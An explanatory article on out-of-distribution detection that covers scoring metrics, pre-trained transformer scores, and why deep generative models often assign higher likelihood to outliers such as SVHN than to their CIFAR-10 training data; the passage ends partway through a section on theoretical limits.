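# Out-of-distribution detection with pre-trained transformers and with deep generative models

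## How a model can tell that an input is unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a single input comes from the same distribution as a model's training data. An input that does is in-distribution, or familiar, and any other input is out-of-distribution, or an outlier. Detection is needed because a neural network produces an output for any input. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs must label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other, and may do so with high confidence. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of medical diagnosis, where a system would do better to pass an unfamiliar case to a human expert than to guess.

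*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced the term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), although statisticians had been looking for anomalies for decades. OOD detection overlaps with anomaly detection, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an anomaly can be a rare member of the training distribution. A hairless cat among cat photographs would be an example. An OOD input comes from a different distribution. It may belong to a class absent from the training data (a semantic shift) or to a known class in an altered form, such as a cartoon of a cat (a covariate shift). Most benchmarks test for semantic shift.

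### A score and a threshold

A detector consists of a function $S$ that turns an input $x$ into a number, and a threshold $\lambda$. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, which describes a common benchmark for the field, write it as

$$G(x)=\begin{cases}1\ (\text{OOD}) & \text{if } S(x)\ge\lambda\\ 0\ (\text{in-distribution}) & \text{if } S(x)<\lambda\end{cases}$$

so that a high score means "unfamiliar". Papers that work with a confidence score flip the sign, which changes nothing else.

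A detector can tell from a single input which distribution it came from only if the two distributions produce different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore define OOD to require a region that holds nearly all of the outliers' probability and almost none of the familiar data's. They enforced this by hand when they used the TinyImageNet collection as outliers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, first removing 1,203 images that overlapped with CIFAR-10.

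Lowering $\lambda$ catches more outliers but also raises more false alarms. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, as $\lambda$ varies over its full range. The area is also the chance that a random outlier gets a higher score than a random familiar input, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. A value below 0.5 means the score tends to be higher for familiar inputs than for outliers.

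Suppose three familiar inputs have anomaly scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two outliers have scores of 3 and 5. There are six ways to pair an outlier with a familiar input. The outlier at 5 scores higher than all three familiar inputs, and the outlier at 3 scores higher than the inputs at 1 and 2 but not the one at 4. The outlier has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

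A second measure, FAR95, evaluates a detector at a single threshold. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the probability that a familiar input raises a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of the outliers. Lower is better. In the example, catching 95% of two outliers means catching both, so the threshold must be 3. The familiar input at 4 then raises a false alarm, and FAR95 is 1/3. Some papers instead set the threshold using the familiar inputs. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) keeps 95% of them and reports the share of outliers caught. With the same five scores, that puts the threshold just above 4 and catches one of the two outliers, so figures from the two conventions cannot be compared directly.

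Neither AUROC nor FAR95 accounts for how rare outliers are in practice. If one input in a thousand is an outlier, a FAR95 of 5% means about fifty false alarms for every outlier caught.

### Near and far outliers

Some outliers are much harder to spot than others. Winkens and colleagues distinguish near-OOD inputs, which are close in meaning to the training classes, from far-OOD inputs, which are unrelated to them. For example, a system that detects diseases will often receive data from patients with atypical combinations of diseases (near-OOD), but seldom from a completely broken sensor (far-OOD).

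The usual example comes from *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) and uses a model trained on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes include fish, flowers, trees and vehicles. House numbers from the SVHN data set are far-OOD for this model because digits resemble none of its classes. CIFAR-10, which includes cats, horses and trucks, is near-OOD. Before pre-trained transformers, the best detectors reached an AUROC close to 99% on SVHN and about 85% on CIFAR-10.

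Closeness also varies within one data set. Winkens and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and treated each class of CIFAR-100 as a separate set of outliers, ordered by its similarity to the CIFAR-10 classes. Leopards are towards the near end because CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs, while oak trees and oranges are farther away because it contains nothing like them.

Benchmarks define near and far outliers differently. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near outliers differ from the training classes only in meaning, while far outliers also differ visibly in style. Zhang and colleagues sort the outliers for CIFAR by content in much the same way. They found content too ambiguous for ImageNet, which has 1,000 diverse categories, so they grouped its outlier sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near outliers for ImageNet are therefore harder to detect by definition.

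Studies in this area often use the same few image datasets. Most of the sizes below come from Hendrycks and Gimpel and from Zhang and colleagues; the SVHN count is from *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026).

| Data set | Contents | Format and size |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships, trucks | 32×32 colour; 50,000 training and 10,000 test images |
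| CIFAR-100 | 100 classes of animals, plants, vehicles and household objects | Same format and size as CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN | House numbers from Google Street View | 32×32 colour; 26,032 test images |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28×28 greyscale; 60,000 training and 10,000 test images |
| FashionMNIST | Articles of clothing | 28×28 greyscale |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | Colour photographs, which researchers usually shrink |
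| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 categories | About 1.2 million training images; a larger version, ImageNet-21k, serves for pre-training |

Many generative models accept inputs of only one size, so researchers often pair datasets whose images have the same size, such as FashionMNIST with MNIST and CIFAR-10 with SVHN.

### Flagging inputs of low likelihood

In 1994 Christopher Bishop, in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, identified novel input data as an important source of error in industrial neural networks, and tested a measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, cite him for a rule that later papers took up. Alongside the network that makes predictions, train a second model to estimate the density $p(x;\theta)$ of the training inputs, where $\theta$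 stands for the model's parameters. Then refuse to predict wherever that density is low. As a score, the rule is simply

$$S(x)=-\log p(x;\theta).$$

Density-based detection needs no class labels or examples of outliers, but the density is hard to model. A standard formula such as a single Gaussian fits images poorly, so researchers turned to deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn the distribution of their inputs. Four families of these models are relevant here, and they obtain a likelihood in different ways.

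An autoregressive model puts the values of an input in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of the whole input:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{D}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $D$ is the number of values. PixelCNN does this for pixels, and most language models do it for pieces of text. The likelihood is exact.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that a hidden code $z$, usually much shorter than the input, lies behind each input. The likelihood is then an average over every possible code, which is too expensive to compute. A VAE gets around this with a second network, the encoder $q(z\mid x)$, which proposes plausible codes for a given input, and with a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

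$$\log p(x)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)]-\mathrm{KL}[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)].$$

The first term is higher when the model can reproduce the input from the proposed codes. The second, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the distribution of proposed codes differs from $p(z)$, the model's assumed distribution for codes in general. The right-hand side is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

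A normalizing flow is an invertible function $f$ that maps an input to a vector $z$ of the same size, in such a way that the vectors follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives an exact likelihood:

$$\log p_x(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The second term, the volume term, corrects for stretching. In one dimension, $f(x)=2x$ stretches a short interval to twice its length, so the density at $x$ is twice the density at $f(x)$. For an image with thousands of values, the determinant would take a lot of computation, so practical flows use layers that make it easy to compute. One common kind copies half of the values unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. The log-determinant of such a layer is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. Glow, the flow that Nalisnick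 and colleagues studied most closely, consists largely of layers like this.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) write the noising process as $X_t=\alpha_t X_1+\beta_t X_0$, where $X_1$ is a clean training image, $X_0$ is Gaussian noise, and the weights shift from all noise at $t=0$ to all image at $t=1$. A network learns to predict the clean image, or equivalently the noise, from $X_t$ by minimising the squared error. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

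Diffusion models can give more than one likelihood score. One is the negative ELBO, which Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) include among their baselines in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. Another comes from treating the path between image and noise as a continuous flow. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes this log-likelihood as the log-probability of the latent vector plus an integral of the flow's divergence, the continuous counterpart of the volume term. Many diffusion-based detectors score an input by how badly the model restores it after noise is added, without using the likelihood. Generative adversarial networks, another family of image generators, play little part here because evaluating their likelihood was an open problem when Nalisnick and colleagues ran their tests.

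Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension,

$$\text{BPD}(x)=-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D},$$

where lower means more likely. A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ values, each an integer from 0 to 255. A model that knew nothing and gave all 256 integers the same chance would score 8 bits per dimension. Small differences on this scale are enormous differences in probability, because a gap of one bit per dimension between two such images means that the model rates one of them $2^{3072}$ times as likely as the other. Strictly speaking, flows give densities, which are not probabilities until someone integrates them over a region. Adding a little noise to the pixels during training narrows the gap, and the literature says "likelihood" for both.

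Why should outliers receive a low likelihood? Training by maximum likelihood looks for the parameters that make the training inputs as probable as possible. Nalisnick and colleagues spell out what this amounts to. If $p^*$ is the true distribution of the data, $H[p^*]$ its entropy and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ the training inputs, then

$$\mathrm{KL}[p^*\,\|\,p_\theta]\ \approx\ -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n;\theta)-H[p^*].$$

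Image models often give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones, even though they are trained to raise the average log-likelihood of the training data. Since the entropy of the true distribution does not depend on the model, this training brings the learned distribution closer to the true one. Total probability is 1, so a model that adds probability around photographs of dogs and trucks must remove it from elsewhere, and images of house numbers, which never occur in the training data, would be expected to lose some of it. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) write in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that such models "seem a natural fit" for out-of-distribution detection. But the training objective contains no term for outliers, and the fixed total limits only the overall probability outside the training data, not the density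 at any particular point there.

### Scoring the outputs and representations of a transformer

The other approach examines the outputs or internal activations of a network trained for another task, typically classification, without modeling the distribution of the raw input.

A transformer is a network that splits its input into pieces, such as word fragments or square image patches, and represents each piece as a vector. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture of the others, using weights that depend on the vectors' contents. BERT is a transformer for text, and the Vision Transformer (ViT) is one for images. Developers first train such a network on a large, general dataset, a step called pre-training. BERT learned to fill in hidden words, and the ViT in the experiments of Fort and colleagues learned to classify images from ImageNet-21k. CLIP,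 which handles both images and text, learned from 400 million captioned images.

Developers then fine-tune the network by attaching a new output layer for the classes they care about and continuing training on a smaller data set, such as CIFAR-100. "In-distribution" then refers to that smaller data set, regardless of what the earlier training data included. Developers can instead skip fine-tuning, keep the network frozen, and use only its representations, the vectors of activations that it computes for each input.

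A toy example from Winkens and colleagues suggests why broad training might help. Their inputs have two coordinates, and the two classes differ only in the first. A classifier trained on these labels does not need to represent the second coordinate, so it cannot detect an outlier that is unusual only in that coordinate, and the detector's AUROC is 0.67. When they added a training objective that makes the network distinguish individual inputs, the representation retained the second coordinate and the AUROC rose to 1.00.

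The simplest score uses the classifier's confidence. For each class $c$ out of $K$, the last layer produces a number $\ell_c(x)$, the logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p(y=c\mid x)=\frac{e^{\ell_c(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\ell_k(x)}},\qquad S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=-\max_c\,p(y=c\mid x).$$

A classifier's maximum softmax probability can serve as an unfamiliarity score if it is negated, so that lower confidence gives a higher score. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this in 2016, though they knew that the confidence itself is misleading. When they fed random noise to a classifier of MNIST digits, its average confidence was 91%. But the classifier was even more confident about most real digits, so ranking inputs by the score still separated digits from noise, with an AUROC of 90%.

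Lee and colleagues proposed measuring distance in the representation instead. Let $z$ be the representation of $x$, often the activations just before the output layer. From $N$ labelled training inputs, $N_c$ of them in class $c$, compute the mean of each class and one covariance matrix that all classes share:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}z_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top.$$

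The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$S_{\text{class}}(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much the familiar data vary along it. A displacement of 2 adds $2^2/4=1$ to the score along a direction with variance 4, but 16 along a direction with variance 0.25. Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption with the known result that if the representations of each class follow a Gaussian and all classes share a covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. The converse does not hold, and they say only that a softmax classifier's features "might" be Gaussian. They prefer distance to confidence because a classifier can be very sure about an input far from every class if the input is also far from the boundary between classes.

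Class labels are often missing, especially for text. Barkley and colleagues therefore use a label-free version with a single mean and covariance for all the training representations:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i,\qquad d_i=z_i-\mu,\qquad \Sigma_{\text{global}}=\lambda I+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i\,d_i^\top,$$

$$S_{\text{global}}(x)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma_{\text{global}}^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small positive constant, unrelated to the detection threshold, that keeps the matrix invertible. Up to a constant and a factor of two, $S_{\text{global}}$ is the negative log-density of $z$ under one Gaussian. The label-free detector therefore applies Bishop's low-density rule with one of the simplest density models. On the representations of large pre-trained transformers, it separates outliers far better than complex generative models do with the likelihood of raw pixels.

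## Measurements of outliers that generative models rate as more likely

In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether the low-density rule works with modern generative models. They trained one Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and computed the likelihood of house numbers from SVHN. They trained another on FashionMNIST and computed the likelihood of handwritten digits from MNIST. Both models assigned higher likelihoods to these unfamiliar images than to images from their own datasets, the opposite of what the rule assumes. Their version of Glow was small enough to fit on one GPU, but it still generated good samples and scored 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, against 3.35 for the full-sized original.

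| Images scored (average bits per dimension) | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same data set | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Outliers | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| An image of one constant value | 0.589 (grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random pixel values | 15.773 | 8.686 |

SVHN images score 1.075 bits per value lower than CIFAR-10 test images, a gap of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values of an image. An ideal compression program built on this model would need roughly 10,640 bits for an average CIFAR-10 photograph and 7,340 for an average SVHN house number. A Glow trained on SVHN scored 2.057 bits per value on SVHN test images, only about a third of a bit lower than this model, which was trained only on images of animals and vehicles.

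Likelihood does reject some outliers, such as random pixels, which score far worse than the 8 bits per value of a uniform distribution. But a plain grey square is much more likely under the CIFAR-10 model than the average training photograph.

### Checks on the result

A few extreme images can distort an average, so Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the log-likelihoods of all the images. The whole SVHN histogram lies on the high-likelihood side of the CIFAR-10 histogram. Overfitting does not explain the gap either. The model scores its CIFAR-10 training images only 0.078 bits per value better than unseen CIFAR-10 images, but it scores SVHN images about one bit per value better than the training images.

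A Glow model trained on CelebA faces also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CelebA. A Glow model trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihood to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet, by a wide margin for SVHN and a modest one for the two CIFAR sets.

Like Glow, the earlier flow RealNVP rated outliers as more likely, and so did a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder on both of the original dataset pairs. A PixelCNN computes an exact likelihood without an invertible map, and a variational autoencoder computes only a bound on the likelihood, so neither invertibility nor approximation can be the common cause.

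The volume term in Glow's log-likelihood was one possible cause. Nalisnick and colleagues split the log-likelihood into its two parts and found that the latent vectors of SVHN images were slightly less likely than those of CIFAR-10 images, as they should be, but the volume term was much higher for SVHN and outweighed the difference. They then rebuilt Glow with layers that only shift values and never scale them by an amount that depends on the input, which makes the volume term the same for every image. This model still rated SVHN images as more likely than CIFAR-10 images.

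Stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had a higher likelihood than the in-distribution data throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained Glows barely changed the gap.

When the training and outlier datasets are swapped, the outliers receive lower likelihoods, as expected. A Glow model trained on SVHN assigns lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and one trained on MNIST assigns lower likelihood to FashionMNIST than to MNIST. Nalisnick and colleagues link the direction of the asymmetry to the smaller variance of SVHN's pixel values. Because of this asymmetry, simply reversing the score to flag images with high likelihood would not work. The reversed score would detect SVHN images with a model trained on CIFAR-10, but it would miss CIFAR-10 images with a model trained on SVHN, and random noise with either model.

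### Two parallel reports, and a test on text

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) independently reported the same failure in *WAIC, but Why?*. Their Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of only 7.5% for detecting SVHN, which means that in more than 92% of random pairs, the SVHN house number was rated as more likely than the CIFAR-10 photograph. A variational autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 42.3% for detecting MNIST, below the 50% expected from guessing, whereas one trained on MNIST separated FashionMNIST perfectly.

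Their other results varied widely with the type of outlier. The CIFAR-10 model reached 93.8% on shrunken ImageNet photographs and 100% on noise, but only 50.6% on CIFAR-10 test images turned upside down, so its likelihood barely distinguished these from upright images.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, found that PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, can rate outliers as more likely than images like those it was trained on. When trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 15.8% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and detecting 95% of the SVHN images meant also flagging 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much closer to the training data, the AUROC was 52.4%, hardly better than guessing. The SVHN test is not intrinsically hard, since an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in the same paper reached an AUROC of 91.8%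 on it using only its maximum softmax probability.

The paper's main proposal, outlier exposure, is to train a detector on examples of known outliers in the hope that it will recognise others. For PixelCNN++ the examples came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of pictures from the web, after Hendrycks and colleagues had removed every image that also appears in the CIFAR sets. For a familiar image $x_{\text{in}}$ and an outlier $x_{\text{out}}$, the added loss is

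$$\max\{0,\ M-\log p(x_{\text{in}})+\log p(x_{\text{out}})\},$$

where $M$ is the number of pixels. The loss disappears only when the outlier's log-likelihood is lower than the familiar image's by at least one unit per pixel. Two passes of this training raised the AUROC on SVHN to 75.8%, although the training outliers were general web images and not a collection of house numbers. A PixelCNN++ can therefore represent a better ordering, but ordinary likelihood training did not produce it. Even the improved detector raised false alarms on 86.9% of familiar images when it caught 95% of the house numbers.

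Hendrycks and colleagues also tested language models, where likelihood was a weak detector of outliers but did not generally rate them as more likely than in-distribution text. They trained recurrent networks on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, and used web text as outliers: answers to questions, emails, newsgroup posts, product reviews and weblogs. The score was the average number of bits per character over 150-character passages, or per word over 70-word passages.

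| Language model | Mean AUROC | Range over the five kinds | Mean AUROC after outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 77.5% | 68.9–82.1% | 86.3% |
| Words | 81.2% | 77.8–88.0% | 99.2% |

All ten AUROCs are well above 50%, but an AUROC can be high even when a model rates some outliers as very likely. To catch 90% of the outliers, the character model had to flag 99% of the familiar passages, so it must have rated at least a tenth of the web text as more predictable than nearly all the news. The word model had to flag 48.5%, and outlier exposure with Wikipedia text reduced that to about 1%. These were small recurrent models trained on one collection, so the results do not establish that text models generally avoid inversion.

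### Later flows and diffusion models

Image generators improved a great deal after 2018. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), Kamkari, Ross and colleagues tested flows and diffusion models on pairs of datasets, using each dataset once as the training data and once as the outliers. The plain likelihood had the following AUROCs (Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters).

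| Trained on | Outliers | Flow | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.360 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.240 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.952 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 0.796 | 1.000 |

The diffusion model is as wrong as the flow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but it is right on FashionMNIST against Omniglot, where the flow fails badly, so the type of model matters for some pairs. The CelebA row also differs from the result of Choi and colleagues, whose Glow reached 75.6% on that pair. Kamkari and colleagues used a simplified, cropped version of CelebA, which may explain part of the disagreement. Image preparation can matter this much. *The Signal in the Noise* cites a diffusion-based detector that does not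 use the likelihood. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the faces to CIFAR-10 size instead of enlarging the CIFAR-10 images. Enlarging had blurred the CIFAR-10 images, and the detector could detect the blur.

The SVHN result has been more consistent across studies. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) reports it for another diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, and *The Signal in the Noise* reports it for a continuous flow trained by flow matching. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, also observed it with Glow and found that adding slight noise to the SVHN images reversed the likelihood order.

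Kamkari and colleagues write that these models never generate the outliers they rate so highly. A model trained on CIFAR-10, for example, generates images that resemble CIFAR-10. The flow they trained on FashionMNIST gave its own generated clothes a notably lower likelihood than it gave MNIST digits, and they found similar cases among colour images. This is possible because these likelihoods are densities, and a region with very high density can still hold almost no probability if its volume is tiny. Good samples are therefore no evidence that a model's likelihood will detect outliers.

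### Why tables of data rarely show the effect

One result from Choi and colleagues suggested that generative models do not rate outliers as more likely on every kind of data. They trained a variational autoencoder on normal credit-card transactions only, and its likelihood separated fraudulent transactions from normal ones with an AUROC of 94.6%. A classifier trained with examples of fraud reached 99.1%. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (February 2026), Kim, Phee and Yoon examined whether likelihood works this well on tabular data in general.

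Kim and colleagues used all 47 tabular data sets in ADBench, a public benchmark for anomaly detection, to avoid picking favourable ones. For each, they trained a simple flow called NICE on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. They ran 13 other detectors on the same data, six classical and seven based on deep learning. The flow's likelihood had the highest mean AUROC, 0.858, and the best other detector had 0.836. They tuned each method to get the best average AUROC over these same data sets. That requires labelled anomalies, which a user would seldom have, but every method had the same advantage.

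A low AUROC can mean that the likelihood is misleading, or merely that the anomalies are hard for any method to find. To tell these apart, Kim and colleagues count a data set as showing the effect only if two conditions hold. If $A_0$ is the AUROC of the likelihood and $A_1,\dots,A_k$ are those of the rival detectors, they require

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\#\{i:A_i>A_0\}>\beta\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{i:\,A_i>A_0}(A_i-A_0)>\gamma.$$

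A data set qualifies only if most competing methods beat the likelihood on it, each by a substantial margin. With $\beta$ between 8/13 and 12/13 and $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 0.6, none of the 47 data sets qualified.

The second condition is very demanding, because a single rival that beats the likelihood only slightly is enough to keep a data set from counting as a failure, however badly the likelihood does against the rest. Kim and colleagues got the same result when they used the average or largest margin instead of the smallest, but that is because no rival beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any data set, well below the smallest $\gamma$ in that range. The raw counts are better evidence. The likelihood fell below 0.5 on only one of the 47 data sets, yeast, where it scored 0.465, far above the 0.06 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Eight of the 13 rivals also scored below 0.5 on yeast, and the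 best scored only 0.632.

Kim and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The first is that most ADBench data sets have fewer than 100 features, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the familiar data are so much more varied than the outliers that their entropy is higher by more than the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the outliers' distribution from the familiar one, even a perfect model gives the outliers a higher likelihood on average. (The divergence is finite only if the familiar distribution could itself produce the outliers.) For independent features, they prove that a lower bound on the familiar data's average advantage in likelihood is negative in this case and falls in proportion to the number of features. Intuitively, many small differences in the wrong direction add up faster than the random variation that might mask them.

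They tested this by compressing images into a smaller number of roughly independent components and training a flow on those. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. For CelebA against SVHN, it rose from 0.121 to 0.471. The trend fits the theory, but all three pairs of this kind stayed below 0.5 even at 30 components, a typical number of features for a table, so having few features cannot be the whole explanation.

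The second reason is that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, while the columns of a table often measure unrelated things. To compare the two, Kim and colleagues estimated each data set's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and divided it by the number of features. The ratio was at most 2% for four standard image sets, and about 0.4% for CIFAR-10. Four tabular sets they list as examples had ratios between 39% and 81%. They do not extend their conclusion to tables with very many columns or strongly correlated ones, such as genomic data.

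A flow can also avoid the problem on images if it models neural-network representations instead of pixels. ADBench includes ten sets of such representations, made from images and texts, and on nine of them the flow's likelihood beat all the other deep-learning methods. Some of those wins were over weak competition, with an AUROC of only 0.584 on the SVHN vectors, but the AUROC reached 0.953 on the CIFAR-10 vectors. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* shows that, on the original pair of datasets, the likelihood of raw pixels is higher for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. A likelihood model of a CIFAR-10 classifier's representations separates the two better.

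## Mathematical arguments over whether the model or the test is at fault

A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath see two possible explanations. The first is that house numbers truly have a high likelihood under the distribution that CIFAR-10 comes from, in which case the low-density rule is the wrong test and would fail even with a perfect model. The second is that training estimated the distribution badly, so house numbers have a high likelihood only under the model. In that case, the rule may be sound and the model needs repair. The true distribution of CIFAR-10 is unknown, so researchers have argued the question mostly with proofs and small constructed examples.

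Below, $P$ is the true distribution of the familiar data, $Q$ is the distribution of the outliers, and $P_\theta$ is the model's estimate of $P$. Their densities, or probabilities for discrete data, are $p$, $q$ and $p_\theta$.

### Likely outcomes that almost never happen

Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads. It is $3^{25}$ (about 850 billion) times as likely as any one sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails, because 25 of its flips have probability 3/4 instead of 1/4. Yet 100 heads comes up only about once in three trillion attempts, while exactly 75 heads comes up in about 9% of them, because about $2.4\times10^{23}$ different sequences have exactly 75 heads and only one has 100.

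Anyone who saw 100 heads in a row from a coin with a known bias towards heads would suspect a different coin. But the low-density rule gives that sequence the lowest anomaly score of all, even when the coin's exact bias is known.

Information theorists have a name for the sequences that do turn up. If $H=-\mathbb{E}[\log p(x)]$ is the entropy of a distribution, the typical set contains every series of $N$ independent draws for which

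$$\left|-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n)-H\right|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. When $N$ is large, this set holds nearly all the probability. One flip of the coin has an entropy of 0.811 bits, so 100 flips have 81.1 bits, and a sequence with 75 heads has a negative log-likelihood of exactly that. The run of 100 heads has only 41.5 bits. It lies far outside the typical set because its likelihood is too high.

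A Gaussian in many dimensions behaves the same way. Its density is highest at the mean, but with unit variance in each of $d$ dimensions, nearly all draws lie in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is about 55. The log-density is higher at the mean than in the shell by about $d/2$, or 0.72 bits per value. Under Glow, the log-likelihood of SVHN is higher than that of CIFAR-10 by 1.075 bits per value, a difference of the same order.

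In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured that image models behave this way too. Their FashionMNIST model had assigned a higher likelihood to an all-black image than to any other input they tried, but it never generated one. They therefore proposed flagging inputs with unusually low or unusually high likelihood. For a single image, the image's many values have to serve as the $N$ draws, and the formula is then exact only if those values are independent under the model.

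This conjecture concerned the model's own typical set, but later authors extended it to the typical set of the data. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020), for example, describes the argument as a reason to check whether an input falls in the typical set of the familiar distribution itself. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath object to this stronger claim, which they call the typical-set hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, images of house numbers lie in a region where the true CIFAR-10 density is high but the total probability is so small that no such image has ever appeared in the data.

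Photographs may not have a typical set of this kind. Wang and colleagues say they know of proofs of the thin-shell behaviour only for special families, such as distributions whose log-density is concave. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, estimated the log-probabilities of natural images with a diffusion-like model and found that they vary widely with an image's content, whereas in a thin shell they would all be nearly equal.

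Wang and colleagues also have some evidence that the model may not be at fault. They fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to the pixels of CIFAR-10, and its likelihood detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.02. When they used the same Gaussian to look for leftover correlations between an image's values, the AUROC was 0.95. They conclude that a failed likelihood test does not necessarily mean the model is badly calibrated. That seems right, and the experiment shows that the inversion does not require a deep network. But because a Gaussian is a poor model of photographs, the experiment cannot show that the inversion would persist in a correct model.

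### No detector works against every kind of outlier

Zhang and colleagues first describe a limit on every detector, whether or not it uses a generative model. A detector reduces an input to one number, $\phi(x)$, and two different distributions of inputs can produce the same distribution of that number.

In the coin example, suppose each outlier is a sequence produced with the same coin and then sorted so that all the heads come before all the tails. The number of heads has the same distribution in sorted and unsorted sequences, and the likelihood depends only on that number. Any threshold on the likelihood therefore flags both kinds equally often, so the AUROC is 0.5, even though a person would notice the sorting at once.

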